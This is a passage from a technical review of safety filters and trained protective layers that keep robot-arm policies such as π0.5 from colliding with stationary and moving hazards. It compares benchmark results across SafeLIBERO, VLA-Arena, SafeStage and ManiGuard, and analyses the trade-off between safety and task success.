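To test AEGIS, the same team built SafeLIBERO, the benchmark of stationary obstacles that both *SafeDojo* and O'Mahoney and colleagues later used. It takes four tasks from each of four LIBERO suites and adds an obstacle at two levels of difficulty, which gives 32 scenarios. Each scenario is run for 50 episodes, for a total of 1,600. Episodes can last up to 300 steps in three of the suites and up to 550 in the suite of long tasks.

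| Suite | π0.5: avoided collision | π0.5: success | With AEGIS: avoided collision | With AEGIS: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0% | 59.3% | 68.0% | 68.5% |
| Goal | 20.0% | 60.0% | 76.5% | 82.8% |
| Object | 18.0% | 57.5% | 71.3% | 72.5% |
| Long | 16.5% | 54.3% | 59.8% | 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1% | 57.8% | 68.9% | 67.5% |

The abstract of *VLSA* reports larger gains, 59.16% in avoidance and 17.25% in success. These are percentage points, and they come from an easier version of the test, in which the policy controls the gripper's position but not its orientation.

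A filter that only restricts the robot can still help it finish its tasks. According to *VLSA*, this is because collisions cause later failures, for example when the arm knocks over an obstacle that then blocks the target. On the long tasks, however, success fell by eight percentage points. Avoiding an obstacle can take the arm to places that the policy's demonstrations rarely covered, such as high above the table, and the policy may not recover. Longer tasks presumably give more chances for this to happen.

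When Agarwal ran AEGIS with π0.5 on the same 1,600 episodes but used a different vision-language model, the robot collided in 30.75% of them, almost exactly the 31.1% implied by the table. The benefit depends on the policy, though. In *SafeDojo*'s tests with the OpenVLA-OFT policy, AEGIS cut success by more than a third. Although a filter can run with any policy, some policies perform worse when their commands are changed.

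### Guarding the forearm and following the hazard

AEGIS doesn't cover the forearm or follow a moving hazard. Agarwal's multi-link filter, from September 2026, addresses both gaps and keeps AEGIS's method of naming, locating and enclosing the hazard.

Five ellipsoids cover the robot: one on the gripper, one on the wrist and three overlapping ones along the forearm. Each adds a constraint to the same quadratic program. The policy commands only the gripper, so the filter has to predict how the rest of the arm will move along with it. It uses the arm's geometry to convert the commanded gripper motion into a motion of each ellipsoid:

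$$a_k\, G_k(x)\, u + b_k\, \dot z_k + \alpha h_k \ge 0 \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, 5$$

$G_k$ is this conversion, $a_k$ describes how $h_k$ changes when ellipsoid $k$ moves, and $b_k \dot z_k$ is the effect of rolling its separating plane. The gain is again 10. The elbow, the upper arm and any object in the gripper have no ellipsoid.

The filter follows the hazard using optical flow, which measures how small patches of an image shift from one frame to the next. It tracks a grid of points on the hazard and moves the ellipsoid's centre to match their median shift. This assumes that the hazard stays at the same height and doesn't turn much, which suits a mug sliding across a table better than a hand reaching over it. If the shift is implausibly large or the image no longer resembles the hazard, the filter keeps the last position and searches for the hazard nearby.

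The tracker updates every five steps (0.25 s). An update takes 3.1 ms on a laptop processor, and the quadratic program takes about 2 ms per step. Running the detector again would take nearly 150 times as long as an optical-flow update.

### Six hazard conditions

Agarwal tested the filter with π0.5 in scenes from SafeLIBERO, with the hazard on a scripted path. In the three "escape" conditions, the hazard moves 50, 150 or 300 mm from its starting point and stops. In the others, it moves back and forth over 300 mm, circles with a radius of 25 mm, or stays still. Moving hazards travel at 50 mm/s. Each condition has 624 episodes, from 13 scenes with 48 starting states each.

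One of the comparison methods, OSCBF, works at a lower level than AEGIS. Morton and Pavone (2025), in *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions*, designed it to filter the torques in the arm's joints. A torque changes the arm's speed and affects its position only with a delay, so $\dot h$ doesn't depend on the torque and the ordinary condition can't constrain it. Morton and Pavone therefore apply the condition twice. They define

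$$h_2 = \dot h + \alpha h$$

and require $\dot h_2 \ge -\alpha_2 h_2$. This takes into account that an arm needs time to slow down, which a filter on velocities ignores. OSCBF represents the arm as 21 spheres. In Morton and Pavone's simulations, it ran more than 1,000 times per second with 168 constraints.

| Collision rate by hazard motion | No filter | AEGIS | OSCBF | Multi-link filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
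| Stationary | 83.49% | 22.76% | 57.85% | 21.15% |
| Escape, 50 mm | 72.76% | 42.47% | 57.69% | 25.32% |
| Escape, 150 mm | 53.04% | 40.22% | 41.83% | 24.52% |
| Escape, 300 mm | 45.99% | 29.17% | 31.73% | 22.44% |
| Shuttle, 300 mm | 59.62% | 41.67% | 44.71% | 36.54% |
| Circle, 25 mm radius | 78.85% | 38.14% | 59.94% | 33.65% |
| **Mean collision rate** | 65.62% | 35.74% | 48.96% | 27.27% |
| **Mean success rate** | 62.93% | 62.55% | 65.17% | 61.38% |
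| **Mean safe success** | 29.35% | 44.90% | 41.88% | 50.43% |

The multi-link filter cut collisions by more than half and raised safe success by 21 percentage points. The success rate fell from 62.93% to 61.38%, a difference that is not statistically significant, though the data don't rule out a real loss of more than three points. Safe failures rose from 5.03% to 22.30%. The ranking of the four methods is the same if only recorded contacts count as collisions, and the filter also did better in a small trial on a physical SO-101 arm.

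With the filter, collisions occurred in 21 to 25% of episodes when the hazard was stationary or moved away, and in 34 to 37% when it kept moving (the shuttle and the circle). A person working next to a robot reaches in repeatedly, so the results for the shuttle and the circle are probably a better indication of how the filter would perform near people, though even those hazards are slow.

The multi-link filter had significantly fewer collisions than AEGIS, but its lead in safe success could be due to chance. With the circling hazard, AEGIS had slightly more safe successes (50.32% against 48.72%), perhaps because that hazard stays near its starting point and therefore near AEGIS's fixed ellipsoid.

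OSCBF's high collision rate is only weak evidence against filtering torques. The spheres it uses to model the robot stop short of the open fingertips, and Agarwal used its published settings without tuning them. When Agarwal enclosed the hazard in a sphere instead of the tighter ellipsoid, OSCBF's collision rate in the 300 mm escape condition fell from 31.73% to 25.80%, no longer significantly different from the multi-link filter's 22.44%. A few centimetres of extra padding seem to matter more than the level at which the filter works.

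### What coverage and tracking contribute

Agarwal tested whether guarding more of the arm helps by comparing one ellipsoid with five on the stationary benchmark, with everything else the same. Collisions fell from 31.31% to 25.19%. Success fell from 65.62% to 61.62% and safe success rose from 51.56% to 52.88%, but neither of these two changes was significant. The extra ellipsoids prevented collisions mostly in episodes that already failed to reach the goal with one ellipsoid, or that failed with five because the forearm had less room.

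The 300 mm escape condition shows how much depends on the hazard estimate:

| Source of the hazard's shape and position | Collision rate | Safe success |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 45.99% | 42.15% |
| Estimate frozen at the start | 30.29% | 45.51% |
| New detection at regular intervals | 30.13% | 45.83% |
| Optical flow (the full system) | 22.44% | 56.41% |
| Detected shape, true motion from the simulator | 20.19% | 60.90% |
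| Exact shape and true motion from the simulator | 18.43% | 60.10% |

Repeatedly detecting the hazard brought almost no benefit. To avoid switching to the wrong object, the software accepted a new detection only if it was within 50 mm of the last accepted one. It accepted at least one new detection in only 184 of 624 episodes. With a stationary hazard, repeated detection raised the collision rate by 8.81 percentage points, because the fitted shape changed slightly each time.

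The frozen and repeated-detection versions used a less accurate description of the hazard than the full system, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of tracking. In a separate test that used the same description throughout, the collision rate was 30.29% with the frozen estimate and 21.47% with the true motion. Tracking closed most of that gap, with rates between 22.76% and 24.84% when the tracker updated every 1 to 20 steps.

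That test also suggests that one update per second is enough, but only for a hazard this slow.

The vision-language model still sometimes misnames objects, which the averages don't show. In six of the 624 episodes, it produced the same wrong phrase, and the filter guarded a different object.

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, describe a filter that works without being told which object is the hazard. It reads from inside the policy's network which object the robot is about to approach and treats everything else as an obstacle, though it protects only the gripper from collisions. An image-segmentation network updates the positions at every step, and the whole filter takes 49 ms, just within the 50 ms between commands. For testing, they added obstacles to SafeLIBERO that move for 1.5 s during the episode, on paths meant to cause collisions. Averaged over the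 four suites, the unprotected policy collided in 76% of episodes, a filter with a frozen estimate of the positions in 71% and theirs in 27%. The frozen estimate prevented few collisions here, but it prevented about a third of them in Agarwal's escape condition, where the hazard moves away.

### Why the guarantee does not carry over

The proof that a gripper never crosses the boundary holds only if the hazard is stationary, the filter has exact positions and shapes, and the arm starts in a safe state and moves as the model predicts. Commands must also change continuously, and the quadratic program must always have a solution. Agarwal acknowledges that the working system relaxes these conditions, and treats the fall in collisions as an experimental result, not a proven one.

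At the speeds in this benchmark, errors in the estimated geometry matter more than the missing velocity term. The tracker's position error was about 49 mm, while omitting the velocity term adds an error of only 5 mm in the one-dimensional example, so including it would change little for these hazards. For a hand moving at 1.6 m/s, omitting the term adds 160 mm, which is more than the tracker's error.

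The delay between updates makes this worse. The robot holds each command for 0.05 s, and the filter holds each hazard position for 0.25 s. With these intervals, the slow hazard in the one-dimensional example gets about 13 mm inside the margin before the next update. The hand gets about 0.41 m inside, even if the arm could retreat at any speed.

Perception errors don't explain all the remaining collisions. *VLSA* attributes those of AEGIS to errors in finding the obstacle and to unguarded parts of the arm. But when Agarwal gave the multi-link filter the hazard's exact shape and motion, the robot still collided in 14.44% of episodes, compared with 21.94% when only the gripper had an ellipsoid. Some of these collisions may involve the elbow or an object in the gripper. Others may happen because the simulated controller can move the arm's joints differently from the filter's prediction, even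 when the gripper follows the predicted path.

When the quadratic program has no solution, Agarwal's filter executes the policy's original command, which leaves the robot unprotected when no small correction would have been enough. Park and colleagues stop the arm instead, which is safer near a stationary obstacle but doesn't help if a hand is about to hit the arm. Morton and Pavone let the program break a constraint at a high penalty, so it always returns an answer. They say this enforces safety in most cases but doesn't guarantee it.

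Choosing another of the policy's own plans may not solve the problem either. Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, used an exact copy of the simulation to look ahead in LIBERO scenes without scripted hazards. In one suite, none of 64 candidates was safe in 43% of the cases where the policy's planned chunk was unsafe. Bolla's filter then tries lifting the arm, straight up or away from the nearest object. A filter for moving hazards would need a fallback that also accounts for where the hazard is going.

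Even with better sensors and faster updates, the filter would prevent only some kinds of harm. Bolla points out that geometric filters don't predict contact forces or the motion of objects the robot pushes. If the gripper pushes a cereal box into a glass, the distance between the arm and the glass can stay above the limit. A keep-out zone also can't describe a task such as handing someone a cup, in which the robot has to approach the hand it must not hit.

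## The view that the protective layer should itself be trained

A runtime safety filter corrects one command at a time and leaves the rest of the policy's plan unchanged. Suppose a chunk contains eight commands that each move the gripper 10 mm towards a spoon, and the last one also closes the gripper. If a mug slides past and the filter blocks four of these movements, the gripper closes 40 mm short of the spoon. The policy then has to continue from an unfamiliar position, as sometimes happened with AEGIS on long tasks.

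Some researchers therefore propose leaving the main policy unchanged and replacing the hand-written filter with a second, much smaller network trained to get the arm past hazards. This network could learn to wait for the mug or go around it, and then resume what the policy was doing. Even *VLPSA*, which uses a step-by-step filter, reports that the filter hindered some tasks and suggests using the policy's plan or bringing safety into the learned system earlier.

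### A path without a timetable

*VLA-Stem*, from October 2026, applies this idea to π0.5. The software converts each chunk of eight commands from π0.5 into a reference path of eight future gripper positions and orientations. At each step, the small network receives this path, the arm's current position, and the positions and sizes of up to three obstacles, and produces the command that the robot executes in place of π0.5's. After eight steps, π0.5 uses a new observation to generate the next chunk.

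During training, the network earns a reward for staying near the path:

$$r_{\text{follow}} = e^{-7d}, \qquad d = d_{\text{pos}} + \tfrac{4}{7}\,d_{\text{rot}}$$

Here $d_{\text{pos}}$ is the gripper's distance from the nearest part of the path and $d_{\text{rot}}$ is the difference in orientation there. If distances are in metres, a gripper with the right orientation earns 1 on the path, 0.70 at 5 cm from it and 0.25 at 20 cm, so a short detour keeps most of the reward.

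The algorithm never matches the gripper to a part of the path that it has already passed, but the gripper may stay at one point for as long as necessary, so an arm that waits on the path while a mug goes by keeps its full reward. A rule that compares each command with the one π0.5 planned for that step would penalise the wait. Training the network with such a rule reduced its success rate in a task with moving obstacles from 59.5% to 14.5%.

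The reward for following does not by itself encourage the arm to move on once the mug has passed. That incentive comes from rewards for grasping the object and finishing the task, plus a bonus early in training for progress along the path. Each step with a collision incurs a penalty.

### A teacher that knows more

The small network has no camera images. It learns about the task only through the reference path, which makes it hard to work out how to recover after a large detour. The developers therefore first train a teacher network that also receives information about the target, such as its position. They then freeze the teacher and train the student, the network that will run on the robot, to earn the same rewards while imitating the teacher:

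$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + 0.1\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{student}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}})$$

The first term is the ordinary reinforcement learning objective. The second measures how much the two networks differ in the probabilities they assign to each command. Without a teacher, average success on one task fell from 63% to 14%.

Training starts without obstacles, so that the network learns to follow the path. Stationary obstacles come next and require detours. Moving obstacles come last, when the network also has to learn when to wait. The three stages take about 38, 24 and 21 million simulated steps, including those for the teacher. The total is over five times that of SafeVLA's training, although each step presumably takes less computation because the small network processes no images.

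### Three tasks with moving obstacles

The simulated tasks are picking up a cube (PickCube), putting household objects into a container (Object Stowing) and stacking cubes (StackCube). In the moving-obstacle version, obstacles cross the arm's path at constant speed, timed to arrive when the robot is likely to be there.

The developers compared VLA-Stem with two versions of the AEGIS filter, one that guards only the gripper and one that also guards five links of the arm. They also fine-tuned π0.5 on planned detours, adding waits for moving obstacles. Each result below comes from 3,200 episodes, and only safe successes count as successes.

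| Moving obstacles | PickCube: success | Collisions | Object Stowing: success | Collisions | StackCube: success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 1.3% | 93.3% | 2.6% | 61.6% | 12.5% | 70.1% |
| Fine-tuned policy | 18.7% | 51.6% | 47.8% | 23.3% | 6.4% | 60.7% |
| AEGIS, gripper only | 9.6% | 28.5% | 16.8% | 26.6% | 40.8% | 22.4% |
| AEGIS, gripper and arm | 8.6% | 29.0% | 17.2% | 25.8% | 40.4% | 16.3% |
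| VLA-Stem | 41.5% | 31.2% | 59.5% | 12.0% | 54.2% | 7.8% |

VLA-Stem averaged 52.8% safe success across the six constrained settings, three with stationary obstacles and three with moving ones. The best safety baseline, the gripper-only filter, averaged 23.7%.

The results are mixed on whether it is better to train the policy or filter its commands. With moving obstacles, fine-tuning produced more safe successes than either filter on PickCube and Object Stowing, but fewer collisions only on Object Stowing. On StackCube, its safe success rate was far lower, at 6.4% against about 40% for the filters. According to *VLA-Stem*, the fine-tuned policies often failed at precise movements that the original policy usually managed, such as grasping a carrot.

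On PickCube, VLA-Stem collided slightly more often than the filters, partly because the filters' corrections often spoiled the grasp, so the episode failed before the robot met the harder obstacles. The gripper-only filter failed without colliding in 62% of episodes, compared with 27% for VLA-Stem, which is almost the same as VLA-Stem's failure rate with no obstacles. This is good evidence that the trained layer can avoid an obstacle and still resume the task. On StackCube, VLA-Stem lost this advantage, failing without colliding in 38% of episodes, compared with 37% for the gripper-only filter.

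Some of VLA-Stem's lead may come from extra training on the tasks. Its training rewarded task completion, and on Object Stowing without obstacles it succeeded in 70.6% of episodes, compared with 61.4% for π0.5 alone. A fairer comparison would add a filter to a policy that had the same extra task training.

### The layer does not have to find the obstacle

The main limit of these results is that the simulator gives VLA-Stem the exact position and size of every obstacle. The filters it was compared with received the same information, so this doesn't favour VLA-Stem, but all the scores are probably better than they would be if obstacles had to be detected with a camera. Agarwal's filter also did better with exact information than with estimates. In VLA-Stem's real-robot trials, printed markers on the obstacles made them easy to locate.

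VLA-Stem also seems to receive no obstacle velocities, and its network has no memory, so it may not distinguish an approaching obstacle from a receding one. The network can learn a level of caution that suits the obstacle speeds in its training data, but would probably react too late to something much faster, such as a person's hand. The AEGIS versions in this test don't estimate velocity either, so the experiment doesn't compare VLA-Stem with a filter designed for moving hazards.

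### When failure is already unavoidable

A latent safety filter is a different kind of trained layer, which learns from camera images when to override the policy. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduces the idea with the example of an open bag of sweets. If a robot pulls the closed end up sharply, there is a moment when nothing has spilled but no action can prevent a spill.

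Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a method for finding such states. It works backwards from failure, using the equation

$$V(s) = \min\big\{\ell(s),\; \max_a V(f(s,a))\big\}$$

where $\ell(s)$ is the safety margin now and $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows if the robot takes action $a$. $V$ is the quantity that ShieldVLA's critic estimates, the worst margin still to come if the robot acts as well as possible. A bottle illustrates the calculation, with invented margins:

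| State | Margin now | Best $V$ after one more step | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Leaning on the gripper, which can push it upright | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Tipping over, out of the gripper's reach | 0.3 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Lying on its side | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The tipping bottle still has a positive margin, but its $V$ is negative because every possible next state leads to a fall. A filter based on $V$ should intervene while the bottle is still leaning on the gripper.

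The exact calculation needs a model of how everything in the scene moves and becomes impractical with more than a few variables. Nakamura and colleagues approximate it with a world model, which compresses each image into a list of numbers called a latent state and predicts how it will change. A classifier trained on images of safe and failed states supplies the margin. Reinforcement learning inside the world model then produces an estimate of $V$ and a safety policy trained to keep it high. At run time, the filter predicts the result of the next command and switches to the safety policy if $V$ would be too low.

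In one simulated test, the robot had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. It was allowed to touch and tilt them, so a minimum-distance rule would have been wrong. The filter reduced violations from 36% to 20% of 50 episodes, and the robot completed the task in the other 80%. In one example, $V$ indicated unavoidable failure 14 steps before the classifier detected the fallen blocks.

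### "Avoid the wine bottle"

That filter learns a single constraint and must be retrained for a different one. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user specify the constraint at run time with an image of what should not happen. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) takes the constraint as a sentence, such as "avoid the wine bottle".

Telling the policy what to avoid doesn't reliably work. When Tabbara and colleagues instructed π0.5 not to hit or grasp any object, it still tried to grasp a bowl and repeatedly hit a box on the way. Their filter uses π0.5's vision-language network to encode the camera images, the written instruction and the arm's position together. A critic then estimates whether the policy's proposed command can still lead to a safe outcome. If not, the filter tries variations of the command and chooses the closest one that passes.

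They tested the filter in simulation with scripted controllers that ignored the constraint. In Safe Grab, the robot moves a block to a goal, and in Safe Wipe it cleans a patch of dirt. The constraint names one or two objects to avoid, chosen from a milk box, a wine bottle and a book. A run can count as successful even if the robot collides with something, and success in Safe Wipe is measured as the share of dirt removed.

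| | Grab: success | Grab: collisions | Wipe: success | Wipe: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 76% | 62% | 84% |
| Language filter, camera images | 40% | 46% | 6% | 72% |
| Filter with exact object positions | 60% | 46% | 9% | 48% |

The filter clearly reduced collisions in Safe Grab, although they still occurred in almost half of the 50 episodes. In Safe Wipe, the reduction with camera images was only six episodes, which could be chance, and the robot removed hardly any dirt. The arm often jittered in front of an obstacle because the controller kept trying to follow its original plan. Training a filter to recognise danger doesn't teach it to resume the task afterwards. VLA-Stem's path reward is meant to teach that.

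The filter did better at directing the robot to the right object. In another task, the robot had to stack three blocks in a specified order, but the controller always reached for the wrong block first. With the filter and camera images, the robot grasped at least one block and never a wrong one in 80% of episodes, though it completed the stack in only 52%.

To check whether the filter distinguished between objects, Tabbara and colleagues sent the arm towards either a named object or an unnamed one. In Safe Grab, the arm hit the named object in 26% of runs and touched the unnamed one in 74%, so the filter wasn't just avoiding everything. With objects absent from its training, such as a moka pot, the figures were 52% and 60%. The filter barely distinguished between these objects, which is a serious weakness in a system meant to accept new constraints.

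Training still depended on exact distances from the simulator. Tabbara and colleagues tested whether vision-language models could label failures instead, but the most accurate of eleven models recognised only 56% of them. The filter is also slow, taking about 220 ms per step to check the alternative commands while the simulation is paused. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s would cover 0.35 m in that time.

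### Would this work for a moving hand?

The hazards in these latent-filter tests were a bottle, a book and a milk box, which stayed where they were unless the robot disturbed them. A person's hand moves on its own, which would create problems that these tests don't cover.

A filter cannot separate two situations if its encoder gives them the same latent state. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures how many safe actions a filter must refuse as a result, by sorting recorded actions into groups with similar latent states. If 30 of 100 safe actions share a group with an unsafe one, a filter that makes one decision per group must refuse at least those 30 to block every unsafe action. In the paper's visual navigation task, a separate encoder trained only on safety labels had the least overlap between safe and unsafe actions.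 But no encoder can recover information that its input lacks. For example, Tabbara and colleagues' filter encodes only the current images, which may not show which way a hand is moving.

The world model can also be wrong about what happens next. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) simulated a car that entered a slippery area and moved 1.5 times as fast as its world model predicted. Existing latent filters reacted too late, and the car crashed. The paper's proposed filter compares each prediction with the next observation and becomes more cautious when the two disagree. It avoided the crash and also reduced failures in simulated tests with a robot arm. But when the prediction errors were larger, more episodes ended unfinished, because the main policy had not been trained to resume after an intervention.

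Reachability also needs an assumption about how the hazard will move. If the filter assumes the worst case, a hand at 1.6 m/s can always catch an arm that moves at 1 m/s, so every state counts as unsafe and the policy never regains control. A less conservative filter has to predict what the person is likely to do. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes filters that infer other agents' intentions during operation, but the tests of these filters used recorded driving scenarios. Changes in the scene are difficult to handle even when the filter doesn't have to infer intentions. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) warns that a single network trained for many obstacle layouts can mistake rare unsafe states for safe ones.

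*A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (Vats, Xia and Figueroa, 2026) tested a reachability filter with a moving hazard, a sphere that a person moved into a robot arm's path. The policy is simpler than a VLA policy. It assigns a fixed velocity to every position, so the filter can calculate the arm's whole future path and its closest approach to the obstacle. With a stationary obstacle, this filter began correcting 0.9 to 2.1 s before the closest approach, compared with about 0.1 s for an ordinary distance barrier. The arm also avoided the moving sphere in the two tasks shown. But motion-capture cameras supplied the sphere's position, and the filter predicted only the arm's motion, treating the sphere as stationary in each calculation.

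## Do policies give up safety for task success?

Runtime filters and trained protective layers often prevent a collision but leave the task unfinished. Without them, many policies finish the task and hit something on the way. Researchers often call this a trade-off between safety and success, but the word can stand for three different claims, which need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
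|---|---|
| Models that succeed more often also violate more constraints | Many models on the same tasks, compared only where they actually reached the hazard |
| Making a policy safer lowers its success rate | One policy, run from the same starting states with and without the protection |
| A policy detects the hazard and heads for the goal anyway | One policy in the same scene with and without the hazard, and a test of whether its network registers the hazard |

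Suppose a robot arm clips a mug while reaching for a spoon. The policy may not have detected the mug, or it may have detected it but never learned to steer around obstacles. It makes sense to say that the policy gave up safety for success only if it could have avoided the mug but took the shorter route instead.

### Are more successful models less safe?

In the paper that introduced VLA-Arena, Zhang and colleagues list a trade-off between safety and performance among their three main findings. They fine-tuned six policies on 50 human demonstrations per task, all from the easiest level. In the DynamicObstacles suite, four of the five tasks are to push a fruit or vegetable between two teapots or mugs, and the fifth is to put an apple on a bowl. The obstacle is stationary at level L0 and moves in a straight line at L1. At L2, two obstacles follow curved paths and the other objects are in new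 positions. The table gives the success rate, then the average cumulative cost per episode:

| | L0: stationary | L1: one moving | L2: two moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 60%, 3.6 | 60%, 5.1 | 26%, 5.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80%, 8.8 | 56%, 3.7 | 10%, 1.8 |
| π0 | 92%, 6.0 | 64%, 3.3 | 10%, 40.2 |
| π0-FAST | 80%, 3.6 | 30%, 8.8 | 0%, 21.2 |
| UniVLA | 26%, 7.1 | 58%, 16.3 | 8%, 6.0 |
| SmolVLA | 32%, 2.1 | 24%, 16.6 | 2%, 0.9 |

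These figures come from the leaderboard that Zhang and colleagues publish with their software. A mirrored copy of the paper prints each suite's costs one row too high, so the costs for moving obstacles appear next to the suite on spilling. Once the rows are aligned, all the moving-obstacle figures match the leaderboard. The two sources differ on one figure in the StaticObstacles suite, OpenVLA's success rate without obstacles, which is 100% on the leaderboard and 60% in the copy.

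The results don't show a trade-off across models. At L2, OpenVLA succeeded more often than π0 and had about a seventh of its cost. At L1, π0 had both the highest success rate and the lowest cost. The rank correlation between success rate and cost would be 1 if more successful models always had higher costs, and −1 if they always had lower ones. Across the six models, it is 0.19 at L0, −0.71 at L1 and −0.03 at L2. The L1 value suggests that more successful models tend to have lower costs, but with only six models, the correlation would have to reach about 0.89 in either direction before chance became an unlikely explanation.

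In the table, success and safety got worse together. From L0 to L2, the six models' average success rate fell from 62% to 49% and then 9%, while their average cost rose from 5.2 to 9.0 and then 12.6. Success fell similarly (73%, 49%, 18%) in the suite with moving distractors, where the benchmark records no cost. The simplest explanation is that the policies had never trained on scenes with moving objects and handled them badly in every respect.

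Zhang and colleagues cite examples from other suites, but these also give mixed support for their claim. They point to OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, which had costs of about 15 on the hardest tasks near a candle or a hot stove. Both succeeded in 20% of those episodes, but SmolVLA had the highest cost, 18.0, and never succeeded. They also cite π0, which had a cost of only 0.5 on the hardest tasks with sharp tools because it achieved nothing, but OpenVLA also achieved nothing there and had a cost of 50.1.

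Their best example is carrying full containers, where UniVLA had the highest success rate (54%) and a cost of 16.4. The rank correlation between success rate and cost in that suite is 0.64, which could be due to chance. With half-filled containers it is exactly 1, but only because every model's cost is ten times its success rate, which looks like a quirk of the scoring.

Even a strong correlation would not show that the policies succeeded by breaking rules, because VLA-Arena doesn't report how many successful episodes were safe. The average cost also doesn't show how many episodes had a violation. π0's 40.2 could mean that the arm stayed against an obstacle for 200 steps in one episode out of five, or for 40 steps in every episode. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version by Zhang and colleagues describes a neglect of safety constraints and doesn't mention a trade-off.

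### Models that never reach the hazard

In some benchmarks, the more successful models commit more violations, usually because weaker models fail before they get near the hazard.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStage*, built 97 simulated tasks that each have a direct but unsafe way to reach the goal and at least one safe way. In 27 of them, the robot has to deal with another object before it can safely move the target, for example a bottle standing on the can it should pick up. Another 40 have a hazard along the route, and in the remaining 30 the robot can leave an object in an unsafe final position, such as too close to the edge of a shelf. Luo and colleagues tested four policies without fine-tuning them for the benchmark. Two of these, DreamZero and Cosmos3, also predict future states of the scene. Each policy ran 2,910 episodes per form of instruction. These are the results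 when the instruction included a general request to be safe:

| | Success, all tasks | Violations, hazard along the route | Violations, unsafe final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3 | 53.4% | 67.0% | 58.9% |
| π0.5 | 42.1% | 70.8% | 61.9% |
| DreamZero | 28.9% | 61.4% | 45.3% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 10.3% | 69.0% | 38.2% |

When a hazard lay along the route, the violation rate was nearly the same for every model, although Cosmos3 succeeded five times as often as GR00T. Unsafe final positions were more common with the two most successful models. This doesn't necessarily mean they gave up safety for success, because a robot has to place the bottle before it can leave it at the edge of the shelf. Luo and colleagues explain GR00T's low rate of unsafe final positions the same way.

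The ManiGuard benchmark measures this effect directly. Peng and colleagues call an episode "engaged" from the moment any part of the arm touches an object that matters for the task. The overall violation rate is then a product:

$$P(\text{violation}) = P(\text{engaged}) \times P(\text{violation} \mid \text{engaged})$$

Peng and colleagues tested three policies without fine-tuning. The policies appeared safe in 78 to 83% of episodes but succeeded at the task in less than 2%. In between half and four-fifths of the apparently safe episodes, the arm never touched a relevant object. Among all episodes in which it did touch one, a violation followed in 30 to 54%.

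Peng and colleagues then fine-tuned the policies on 40 safe demonstrations per task. For π0.5, the violation rate fell overall, but by much less than the risk per engaged episode:

| π0.5 | Engaged | Violations among engaged episodes | Violations among all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 41% | 54% | 22.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 84% | 21% | 17.5% |

For two other policies, training lowered the risk per engaged episode but raised the overall violation rate, from 16.7% to 23.8% for π0 and from 16.8% to 37.3% for SmolVLA. The overall rate rose because the arms did much more after training and had more chances to knock something over. Success rates rose too, so the totals alone would wrongly suggest that the policies gave up safety for success.

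### What protection costs a single policy

Comparing a policy with itself avoids this problem, as long as the scenes are the same. Agarwal's test of the multi-link filter did this with π0.5. Splitting the average rates over its six hazard conditions into the four possible outcomes shows what happened to the collisions that the filter prevented:

| Outcome | No filter | With filter | Change, in percentage points |
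|---|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 29.35% | 50.43% | +21.08 |
| Unsafe success | 33.58% | 10.95% | −22.63 |
| Safe failure | 5.03% | 22.30% | +17.27 |
| Unsafe failure | 32.04% | 16.32% | −15.72 |

With the filter, the collision rate fell by 38 points, while safe successes rose by 21 points and safe failures by 17. The total success rate fell by only 1.55 points, which could be chance. Safe failures more than quadrupled, but looking at them alone would overstate how much the filter hurts task success.

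A small change in the total success rate can hide many lost successes. The filter may have mostly made successes and failures safer, while turning success into failure in only one or two episodes in a hundred. But the totals would be the same if it had turned unsafe successes into safe failures in 17% of episodes and unsafe failures into successes in 16%, which would mean losing more than a quarter of the policy's original successes. Matching episodes by starting state and counting the changes in each direction would distinguish these cases.

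The overall average includes trials in which the hazard stood still, where the filter raised the success rate, so success must have fallen by more than 1.8 points on average in the five conditions with a moving hazard. A moving hazard often leaves the path by itself, whereas a fallen obstacle can block it, so avoiding a moving hazard helps the task less and still requires a detour.

Other combinations of policy and protection gave very different results. In *SafeDojo*'s tests, the AEGIS filter cut the success rate of an OpenVLA-OFT policy by more than a third, and safe successes also fell. In SafeVLA, Zhang and colleagues used training to reduce the cost of violations by 83.58%, while success rose slightly. *VLA-Stem* reports that its trained layer kept the original policy's performance in scenes without obstacles. Protection can lower success, but the size of the loss depends on how well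 the policy copes with the correction.

### Successes are not especially unsafe

If breaking the rules helped policies reach their goals, violations should be more common in successful episodes than in failed ones. In SafeStage, 71% of successful episodes and 69% of failed ones contained a violation when the instruction didn't mention safety. (The figures for failed episodes here follow from the published rates by subtraction.)

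The rates differ by kind of task, however. With a hazard along the route, 51% of successes and 77% of failures were unsafe. Of the three kinds, this is the closest to avoiding a moving object, although the obstacles in the published examples move only if the robot disturbs them. With unsafe final positions, successes were unsafe more often than failures (84% versus 35%), because an episode usually has to reach the final position to be unsafe there.

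ManiGuard shows a similar pattern. The fine-tuned policies broke a rule in 6 to 21% of their successful episodes. π0.5 did so in 6% of its successes, compared with about 30% of the engaged episodes it failed. Part of this gap comes from the mix of tasks. No policy broke a rule when retrieving an object from clutter, and the best one succeeded safely in 81% of those episodes. When placing objects in a cabinet, every fine-tuned policy succeeded safely less than 2% of the time. A single clumsy movement can also both break a rule and fail the task, as usually happens when an arm drops a jar.

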